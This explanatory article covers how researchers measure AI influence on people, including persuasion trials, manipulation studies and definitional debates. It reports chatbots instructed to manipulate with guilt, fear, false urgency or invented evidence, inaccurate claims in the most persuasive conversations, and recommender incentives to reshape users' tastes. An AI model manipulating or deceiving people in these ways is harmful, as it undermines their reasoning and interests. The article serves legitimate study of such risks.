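# Measuring how AI systems influence people: persuasiveness, engagement, dependency, deception and coercion

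## Five different things called influence

Influence by an AI system is any change in a person's beliefs, decisions, feelings or behaviour that would not have happened without the system. Most research on it concerns chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies to users. People consult these chatbots about medicines, investments, elections and marriages. Developers, governments and universities have begun running experiments to measure how much these conversations change people.

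Reports of those experiments use "persuasion", "manipulation", "engagement" and "influence" loosely, sometimes for the same result. Five concepts get mixed up: persuasiveness, engagement, dependency, deception and coercion. Each needs its own evidence, and a study that measures one may have no bearing on the others.

### Influence as a difference between two outcomes

In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about trials at the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's body for testing advanced AI), Gausen defines influence as a system convincing someone to do, believe or feel something that they otherwise would not have. If a man buys a sleep supplement after talking to a chatbot, the chatbot influenced his purchase only if he would not have bought it without the conversation. The proposed EU ban on manipulative AI uses the same test. It covers techniques that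 lead a person to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" (quoted in El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*).

Statisticians define a system's effect on a person using two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what the person does or believes after using the system, and Y(0) is what the same person would do or believe without it. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0). For example, if Y is 1 for a purchase and 0 for no purchase, a chatbot's effect is 1 for someone who buys only because of it, 0 for someone who would buy either way, and −1 for someone who would have bought but whom the sales talk puts off.

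Nobody can observe both quantities for one person, since he either had the conversation or did not. Comparing people who chose to use the chatbot with people who did not is a poor substitute, because anyone who opens a supplement-selling chatbot probably has an interest in supplements already. Random assignment gets round the difficulty. For each participant a computer draws a random number, and that number alone settles who talks to the chatbot. It has no connection with age, income or insomnia, so the two groups are alike on average, apart from chance. The group without the chatbot therefore shows roughly what the other group would have done without it. The difference between the two group means estimates the average treatment effect:

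average treatment effect = average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone ≈ mean outcome with the system − mean outcome without it

If 120 of 1,000 people buy after the chat and 50 of 1,000 buy after reading a plain product page, the chatbot's estimated effect is 12% − 5%, or 7 percentage points. This is a net figure, so nobody can tell from it which people the chatbot won over or how many it put off.

"Without the system" also needs a definition. It can mean no information, a leaflet, a web search or a human salesman, and the same chatbot will have a different effect compared with each. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared a chatbot with static cards that argued for one side. The researchers think unusually convincing cards may partly explain why the chatbot appeared to have a weak effect on health choices.

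### An effect, a pattern of use, a state and two means

| Notion | What it is | Whose property it is | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | An effect: the size of the change in belief or behaviour that a system causes, whatever means it used | The system's, relative to particular people and a particular comparison | Random assignment, then a comparison of beliefs or actions with and without the system |
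| Engagement | A pattern of use: how much, how often and how willingly a person uses a system | The user's and the product's together | Usage logs, and whether people return when they are free not to |
| Dependency | A state: the person needs or craves the system, is distressed without it or cannot cut down, even when it brings little pleasure or benefit | The person's | Reports of craving and of failed attempts to cut down; how the person copes when access stops |
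| Deception | A means: causing, or trying to cause, a false belief, by a false statement or a misleading true one | The system's conduct | A check of its statements, and of the impression they give, against the facts |
| Coercion | A means: getting compliance by threatening or imposing a cost that leaves the person no acceptable alternative | The system's conduct, together with the person's options | A threat or penalty, a person who complies, and no tolerable way out |

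The five things called influence have counterparts in medicine that are easy to tell apart. Whether a pill works, how often patients take it, and whether they become addicted to it are separate questions. If a doctor lies to or threatens a patient to get them to swallow it, measuring the pill's effect will not reveal that. The same distinctions apply to chatbots. Persuasiveness is a difference between two conditions, so it cannot be observed in a single conversation. Dependency can persist after the user has closed the program. An invented statistic is still deception if the user sees through it.

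Manipulation is a means of influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Its opposite is rational persuasion, which uses reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject. Deception is the most familiar way to manipulate someone, but El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a person can also exploit someone's emotions to get what they want without creating any false belief. Coercion is not manipulation because it works openly, and the victim of a threat usually still reasons well about a bad set of options.

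Honest and manipulative influence often occur in the same conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

### One supplement seller in five versions

Suppose a company sells a sleep supplement by monthly subscription and builds five versions of a chatbot to sell it. The first gives accurate evidence and sells well. The second invents a clinical trial. The third threatens to delete users' stored health records if they cancel. The fourth entertains people for an hour but sells no more than a web page would. The fifth plans all of its users' meals until they can no longer plan one alone. A researcher randomly assigns 1,000 people to each version and another 1,000 to a plain product page. The results below are invented for illustration.

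| Version | Subscribed after three months | Believe a false claim about the evidence | Meet a threat on cancelling | Minutes per visit | Cannot plan a day's meals once access stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product page | 5% | 2% | None | 3 | 4% |
| Accurate evidence | 12% | 2% | None | 6 | 4% |
| Invented trial | 12% | 45% | None | 6 | 4% |
| Threat to delete records | 12% | 2% | All who try | 6 | 4% |
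| Hour of entertainment | 5% | 2% | None | 60 | 4% |
| Meal planner | 5% | 2% | None | 10 | 35% |

A company that looks only at subscriptions sees three equally good sellers and two failures. All three sellers have a persuasiveness of 7 percentage points, because persuasiveness measures the change regardless of its cause. The accurate version persuaded customers with evidence they could check. The version with the invented trial stands out only in the column on false beliefs. The threatening version keeps customers who wanted to leave without convincing any of them, which people wouldn't ordinarily call persuasion.

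The two "failures" had no effect on sales but large effects elsewhere. An hour per visit is high engagement, but it doesn't show that users would miss the chatbot if it vanished. People use the meal planner for ten minutes, yet it produces the clearest dependency of the five. A researcher who measured dependency in minutes would wrongly rank the chatbot above the meal planner.

The versions also do harm in different ways. El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harm, the wrong done by the way a person is influenced, from outcome harm, the damage done by what the person then believes or does. The invented trial does process harm to everyone who reads it, including those who never subscribe, because it gives them false evidence to reason with. According to Akbulut and colleagues, outcome harm also requires that the manipulation works and that the resulting change goes against the person's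 interests. A customer who believes in the fake trial, buys the supplement and sleeps better has suffered process harm but perhaps no outcome harm.

Outcome harm can also follow from blameless persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who, for good reasons, gives a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The accurate seller could cause similar harm if it never asked what other medicines a customer was taking.

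The distinction matters in law because the EU's AI Act forbids manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The fake trial is manipulation under DeepMind's definition as soon as a user reads it, but under the Act a regulator would also have to show that it caused significant harm or was likely to.

### Whether a measure captures what it names

Researchers call the general problem construct validity. For tests of language models, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how far a score gives evidence for claims about what the test is supposed to measure. The paper reviews 445 such tests. About 78% defined their target, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the test measured its target.

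A valid measure should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and should not track measures of something else (discriminant validity). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common problems. The first is that a measure can cover too little of its target. Minutes of use, for example, would miss the craving and distress that make up most of dependency. The second is that something irrelevant can change the score. Subscriptions, for instance, would also rise if one version of the seller offered a discount.

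Different tests of persuasiveness can rank the same models very differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published automated tests to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen language models. If the tests measured one ability, they should have ranked the models in much the same order, but seven different models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation. Correcting for random noise raised it only to 0.29.

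Part of the explanation is that the scores reflect both ability and willingness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and in the bottom two on all three stable tests of manipulation. One of those three was a game in which the model tries to get a listener to say a secret word without realizing it, and Fable 5.1 refused in every round. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to argue for false statements, it corrected them instead in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for them, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. A model with a low manipulation score may therefore be very good at manipulation but usually refuse to do it.

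The five tests of rational persuasion agreed with one another fairly well (0.56), while the three tests of manipulation hardly agreed at all (0.03). This difference is based on eight tests and was not statistically significant after correction for the eighteen ways Dementaviciute and colleagues tried grouping them, so it is only a lead for further research.

### Competing classifications

The UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind have both run large trials with human participants, but they divide the subject differently. Gausen lists three capabilities. Deception is deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. Persuasion is directly convincing users to adopt beliefs or take actions. Relationship-seeking is encouraging users to treat the system as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions.

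In DeepMind's scheme, El-Sayed and colleagues divide influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances). They divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues keep this arrangement and set coercion apart as a forced restriction of the person's choices.

The invented trial is "deception" in London's vocabulary and "manipulation" in DeepMind's, so a reader who compares rates of deception and manipulation across their publications would be comparing different things. The threat to delete health records fits in DeepMind's tree but not in Gausen's list. Even in the tree, the boundary is a little blurred, since El-Sayed and colleagues also list threats among manipulative strategies. Relationship-seeking is a main heading for Gausen, but the DeepMind paper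 treats it as one of several ways to build trust, which can then serve honest argument or manipulation.

The AI Security Institute has divided influence in more than one way. *Our Research Agenda* puts overt persuasion, deception and manipulation under one heading and gives separate headings to one-sided emotional bonds and to influence too subtle for the user to notice.

DeepMind's nesting explains why a lie wrongs someone who doesn't believe it. Gausen's list is better at drawing attention to emotional attachment, which a scheme built around persuasion can easily treat as only a means of persuading. But her three categories overlap, as she says, because a system may lie to persuade. Neither scheme has a separate category for dependency, probably because both classify what systems do, and dependency happens to a person.

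### Why text alone cannot show an effect

The easiest tests to run examine only what a model writes. Some check whether it refuses requests to manipulate people. Others have it converse with a simulated user, usually another language model. Seven of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared need such a user. Gausen considers automated tests like these the most common way to evaluate influence at present, and useful because developers can run them regularly.

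Transcripts can establish a system's propensity, meaning how often it uses a given tactic, but not its efficacy, meaning how much its conduct changes what people believe or do. Efficacy is the difference between Y(1) and Y(0), and someone who reads only transcripts has observed neither. The same sentence about a fake trial can persuade one reader, bore another and lead a pharmacist to end the conversation. Gausen adds that influence can build up over repeated conversations and that its severity depends on where the system is deployed, neither of which is visible in a single reply. Simulated users help only to the extent that they respond as people do, and checking that requires human participants. Propensity has also been a poor guide to efficacy so far. In DeepMind's trials, instructing the model to manipulate made manipulative tactics far more frequent, often without any detectable further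 change in the participants.

Trials with people have the opposite gap, because they measure a system's effect but not the means it used. In the supplement example, random assignment establishes that three versions raised subscriptions by 7 points, but the subscription figures don't show the fake trial or the threat. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant who changed their mind may have responded to sound arguments, manipulative ones or both. A researcher has to read what the system wrote to find out which means it used.

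## How persuasiveness is measured

The large trials of political persuasion by AI share one basic design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) used it with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant drew a political issue at random and rated three statements about it from 0 to 100. The average of the three ratings was the participant's starting attitude.

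A computer then randomly assigned each participant either to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Chats lasted two to ten turns. On average, people stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, although they would have earned the same fee for stopping after two turns. Immediately afterwards, participants rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the average treatment effect on that second rating.

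Suppose both groups start at 50, and the chat group finishes at 61 while the control group finishes at 52. The effect is 9 points, not 11, because the control group rose 2 points without any persuasion.

The first rating makes the estimate more precise. People differ over politics by far more than a nine-minute chat moves them, and that spread can hide a small effect. Researchers therefore fit an equation of roughly this form:

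second rating = a + b × first rating + effect × (1 for the chat group, 0 for the control group) + error

Knowing where each person started accounts for much of the spread in where they finish, and what remains is easier to compare.

The control group's task differs between studies. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched an unrelated video or, for one of the issues, might see only a blank page. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had control participants chat with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The neutral chat is the stricter comparison because it also removes any effect of talking to an AI for ten minutes.

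Even with random assignment, a study can overestimate persuasion if people who dislike the chatbot's argument leave before the second rating. In the 2025 study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, and there was some sign that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues reran the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

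### What five points means

A five-point effect is a distance along the scale, averaged over everyone in the group. It does not mean that 5% of people changed sides. Here are three invented groups of 100 people, where any rating above 50 counts as support:

| Before the chat | After the chat | Average change | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 30 | All at 35 | 5 points | 0 |
| All at 48 | All at 53 | 5 points | 100 |
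| All at 30 | Ten at 80, the rest still at 30 | 5 points | 10 |

A researcher has to count the people who switched sides in both the treatment and control groups, because some people cross the midpoint without any attempt to persuade them.

Relative percentages cause a second confusion. In the 2025 study, chatbots told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as possible. The effects were 10.6 and 8.3 points, so the 27% is a difference of 2.3 points on the scale.

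### What raised the effect, and what it did to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 issues, using eight persuasive strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques that campaigners regard well, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than simply telling the model to persuade.

Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also had a small open model draft at least twelve replies at every turn and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about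 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which has worried many commentators, added only 0.4 points.

The same changes tended to make the chatbots less accurate. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. When they told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also looked at the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and contained about 22 checkable claims each rather than the usual 6. About 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

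The evidence suggests that falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). When a chatbot has to produce many claims, it seems to run out of good ones.

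Lin, Czarnek and colleagues applied the method to candidates instead of policies, in experiments that *Nature* published in 2025. Before the 2024 American election, they asked 2,306 people how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is about four times the effect of the advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site. The site reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, while Brewminate reports more than two.

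Effects were much larger, at about ten points, among the 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles who took part before their own elections. Stopping the chatbots from using facts and evidence also reduced the effect here, by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to published reading notes on the *Nature* paper *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

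Whether ten points is impressive depends partly on how persuasive a person would be in the same conversation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that directly compared models with people, covering 17,422 participants and twelve comparisons. Because the studies used different scales, the meta-analysis divided each difference by the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how spread out the answers were. Models and people were effectively tied, with the models ahead by an average of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If the standard deviation were 25 points on a 0–100 scale, that lead would be half a point.

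Chance does not explain roughly three quarters of the variation between the results behind this average. Hölbling and colleagues found no detectable difference by model, format or topic when they tested each one separately. When they put all three into one equation, single messages did worse than conversations by 0.49 standard deviations, and Claude 3 models did worse than GPT-4 models by 0.24. But that equation estimates six numbers from only twelve results, and it also ranks the GPT-3 models above their successors. The researchers warn that it may be fitting noise.

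Randomizing format within one study gives a cleaner test of its effect. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had not found interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but it was a smaller study and could have missed a gap of that size.

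Seven of the twelve pooled comparisons used single messages, and the literature search ended in May 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders in live text chats. A website randomly matched each participant with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the ten policy issues, had about eight hours of paid research time each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

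| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points over the control group | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They included more facts in their chats afterwards, but the improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also counted how many participants changed sides. Of those who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

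The AI's speed explains much of its lead. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it tied with the coached debaters. The limit changed length, delay and number of claims together, so the researchers can't tell from the tie alone which of them mattered. The chat window also slowed the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. A canvasser who could paste in prepared answers might have done better.

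A final experiment measured donations. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but the AI's donors gave about 13 pence more each.

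### How much of the effect lasts

One month after their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36–42% of the immediate effect remained. In the American election experiment, about 34% remained after about 41 days, according to the reading notes on *Persuading voters*.

The longest follow-up in the comparison with experts was in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, when 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also gave the donation participants a new £1 about four and a half months after their chat, and detected no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

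Hackenburg and colleagues had not registered this follow-up in advance, and only some of the original participants returned, though people who had talked to the AI returned as often as those who had talked to a human. The remaining 1.9 points are some evidence that participants weren't just moving the slider to give researchers the result they hoped for, since few would remember to do so half a year later. Because the effect decayed, the immediate figure applies only to decisions made soon after the chat. For a conversation in spring and a vote in autumn, 2 points is a better estimate than 13.

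### What a changed rating leaves open

Chatbots have talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, and the rating scale records both shifts the same way. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims a persuader made predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

Asking participants whether they were misled is a poor way to find out how accurate a persuader was. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. To find out whether a ten-point shift left people better informed, researchers have to check the claims and then test what people believe about the facts.

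A change in someone's rating of a candidate also doesn't necessarily change their vote. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris has moved by the full effect measured in the US, but will still vote for Trump. Ballots are secret, so even a survey after polling day would record only how people say they voted.

Petitions and donations make actions easier to observe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, chatbots tried to get participants to sign real British petitions without revealing that aim. Hackenburg and colleagues summarize that work as showing that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that the fact-heavy style that changes attitudes most is less effective at producing action. A company or campaign that chose its chatbot by attitude scores could therefore choose the wrong one for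 sales or signatures. The donation experiment shows that AI can change behaviour too, but the only money at stake was a pound that the researchers had just given participants.

Older studies often used measures even further removed from behaviour. Of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis, only one measured behaviour, and two used people's ratings of how effective the message seemed. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people can come to think better of a message without changing their attitude to its subject.

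### Why the laboratory effects may not appear in elections

Sceptics object that nobody has seen effects of this size at scale outside experiments, even though chatbots have been widely available for several years. The experiments get more attention from people than campaigns usually do. Participants were paid, and in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* they could not leave the page for the first 30 seconds. In the voter experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long, fact-filled political argument with a machine. Outside a study, voters can close the window and will also hear from the other side.

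Chatbots could shift voters' opinions without anyone noticing, because the methods for detecting such a shift are weak. Suppose one voter in ten has a persuasive conversation with a chatbot shortly before an election, and each conversation moves that voter's rating by 4 points. The national average then moves by 0.4 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference between two polls of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Detecting a 0.4-point shift reliably would take about 120,000 people in each poll. Even then, nobody could attribute the shift to chatbots, because voters also saw the news and there is no version of the same election without AI for comparison. Comparing users with non-users doesn't help much either, because people choose whether to use chatbots and the two groups may differ in other ways.

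This reply works only for small effects. If chatbots had moved most of an electorate by ten points, ordinary polls would have shown it. The missing evidence therefore counts against the more dramatic predictions, but a shift large enough to decide a close race could have gone undetected. The reply also only explains why evidence might be missing. Anyone who claims that chatbots have already swung an election would still have to provide evidence.

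A field experiment could narrow the disagreement by randomizing who receives an invitation to chat and then surveying everyone on the list, including those who ignore it. If one in twenty people invited accepts, and the chat shifts their views by ten points on average, the average effect across everyone invited is half a point. That figure combines persuasiveness with reach. Laboratory studies leave out reach, which Hackenburg and colleagues think may matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, so a campaign could run this experiment if it were willing to randomly exclude some voters.

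## Manipulation as a process and as an outcome

A persuasion trial measures how much a chatbot changes people's views, whether by manipulation or by good argument. To study manipulation separately, a researcher first has to decide what counts as manipulation. Philosophers disagree about that, and their disagreements affect what a test should measure.

### Four accounts and three sales pitches

One common view is that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what people do without letting them think it through. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum instead define it as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally exploits weaknesses in how another person makes decisions. For Noggle, a manipulator induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the facts. Klenk calls manipulation careless influence because the manipulator wants the influence to work but does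 not care whether it shows the other person good reasons to act.

The four accounts give different verdicts on three pitches that an openly commercial supplement seller might make to a tired mother:

| Pitch | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a clinical trial that never took place | No, she reasons well from a false premise | Yes | Yes, a false belief | Yes |
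| Tells her that she is failing her children by being tired | Yes, if guilt decides and not judgement | No, she can see what the seller is doing | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved | Yes |
| Cites true and relevant evidence, but only because evidence sells | No | No | No | Yes, on a strict reading |

The first account has trouble classing the invented trial as manipulation, because the customer's reasoning works well. Definitions that add "or subverting" to "bypassing" cover this case. The open guilt trip is a problem for the hidden-influence account, because the influence is in plain view. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, since the two on average increase together, but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

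Noggle's account classifies both of these correctly, but it needs a standard for which emotions fit the facts. Fear of lung cancer is appropriate in a smoker, so a doctor who frightens a smoker with accurate figures has not manipulated them. An honest mistake can also leave the listener with a false belief, so the account needs a condition about the speaker as well. Klenk's account includes one, but it counts the third pitch as manipulation even though the seller's every claim is true. That pitch is realistic for AI. A company that trained a chatbot purely to persuade would probably get one that cites evidence whenever evidence works and drops it when something else works better.

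None of the four accounts requires the person to end up worse off. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of organ donation, where changing the default on a form greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. Many people approve of the result, but one can still object that the form bypassed the registrants' judgement.

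### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent, and it is unclear whether a language model has any. Carroll and colleagues make this problem easier to handle by separating incentives from intent.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Suppose a recommender system earns reward whenever someone watches a video. The system can keep users watching more easily if their tastes are predictable, so a recommendation that makes someone's tastes more predictable leads to more reward later. Researchers can draw this as a diagram, with one arrow from the recommendation to the user's tastes and another from those tastes to the reward. This path shows that the system has an incentive to change the user's tastes.

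The system may never act on that incentive, for instance because it had too little training to discover it. It can also manipulate people without such an incentive. A language model trained on many examples of guilt-tripping can produce a guilt trip simply because the conversation resembles those examples.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about whether the system has a mind. One way to test for intent is to change the consequences and see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, if a seller's chatbot shames customers into buying brand A, a researcher could switch the commission from brand A to brand B. The shaming looks planned if it follows the commission, and more like a habit of speech if it carries on as before. Other definitions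 require that the system foresaw the result and preferred it to the alternatives, which is hard to establish for a language model because nobody can directly observe its expectations or preferences.

A customer who feels guilty is in much the same position whether the chatbot learned the tactic from its reward or from its training text. The difference matters more to the developer, who has to know which one to change. This is a good reason to define manipulation by how the influence works and to treat intent as a separate question. Otherwise a company could answer every complaint by saying that its chatbot had no intent to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do.

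### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Most experiments avoid the question of intent by writing the goal into the chatbot's instructions. Akbulut and colleagues did this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the largest study of manipulation so far, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They ran separate experiments on public policy, investing and health supplements in each of three countries, with 10,101 participants in total (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India).

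Participants began by giving a view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, they rated a policy such as police use of live facial recognition, divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or said which of two supplements they preferred. One sleep supplement, for example, worked quickly but left some users groggy, while the other was slower and gentler. A computer then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

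- **Explicit steering:** a chatbot with a secret goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics to achieve it.
- **Hidden goal only:** a chatbot with a secret goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Cards:** no chatbot, only a set of information cards that favoured one side.

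After at least five exchanges with the chatbot, or after reading the cards, participants gave their view again. They could then act on it by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group, stake an extra $1 on their investment strategy, or trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

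The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as strengthened if someone who started neutral or already on the favoured side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. A person at 40 who opposed a policy would have to drop to 20 or below. The study's counts give these percentages:

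| Outcome | Explicit steering | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
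| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which can make an effect look larger than it is. After explicit steering, 327 investors flipped and 175 did not, so the odds of flipping were 1.87. After the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is therefore 3.4, although the share of investors who flipped was less than twice as high after explicit steering (65%) as after the cards (35%).

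The chatbots were clearly more effective than the cards at changing beliefs about policy and finance. They also increased petition signing from 34% to about 40%. They had a statistically significant effect on what people did with their money only in finance.

In the health experiment, by contrast, people who talked to the chatbot that had only a hidden goal were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read cards (odds ratio 0.73, confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The health cards were written as reviews by other users, which may have made them more persuasive. Participants also rated the chatbot's knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about health made it stick closely to its script.

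### Why these results don't measure successful manipulation

In nine of twelve comparisons, participants' outcomes did not differ significantly between the chatbot told to manipulate and the chatbot with the hidden goal. The other three comparisons measured changes of belief, one in finance and two in health, and in all three the chatbot told to manipulate was more effective. However, only the chatbot with the hidden goal was also told not to deceive, so a difference between the two could come from the manipulative tactics, the freedom to mislead, or both.

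The comparison with cards does not isolate the effect of manipulation either, because a chatbot, unlike cards, can answer questions. Someone choosing between two funds may learn more from a conversation. This is one reason to call the outcome "persuasive efficacy". Measuring the effect of manipulation itself would have required another chatbot that argued openly for the same side using only sound arguments.

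In the policy experiment, the chatbot with only a hidden goal used a manipulative tactic in 8.8% of its responses. If those responses had been spread randomly, about 63% of five-response conversations would have contained none. Yet 46% of opponents switched sides, compared with 31% of those who read the cards, so ordinary argument probably accounted for much of the effect.

A changed belief was not necessarily harmful, either. The computer chose at random which side to promote, so some people moved towards the safer fund or the gentler supplement. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's own summary of the research, adds that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

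### Counting manipulative cues

Propensity, the other half of the study, is a matter of counting:

propensity = responses containing at least one manipulative cue ÷ all responses

Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, sowing doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They scored only the public policy conversations, where cues appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% with only a hidden goal. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common.

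A language model judged the responses. On clear examples labelled by university experts, 94.8% of its answers were correct. It caught 93.8% of the responses that contained a cue, and 92.8% of those it flagged did contain one. The researchers then assembled a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On this set, its accuracy against the labels of two human labellers fell to 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

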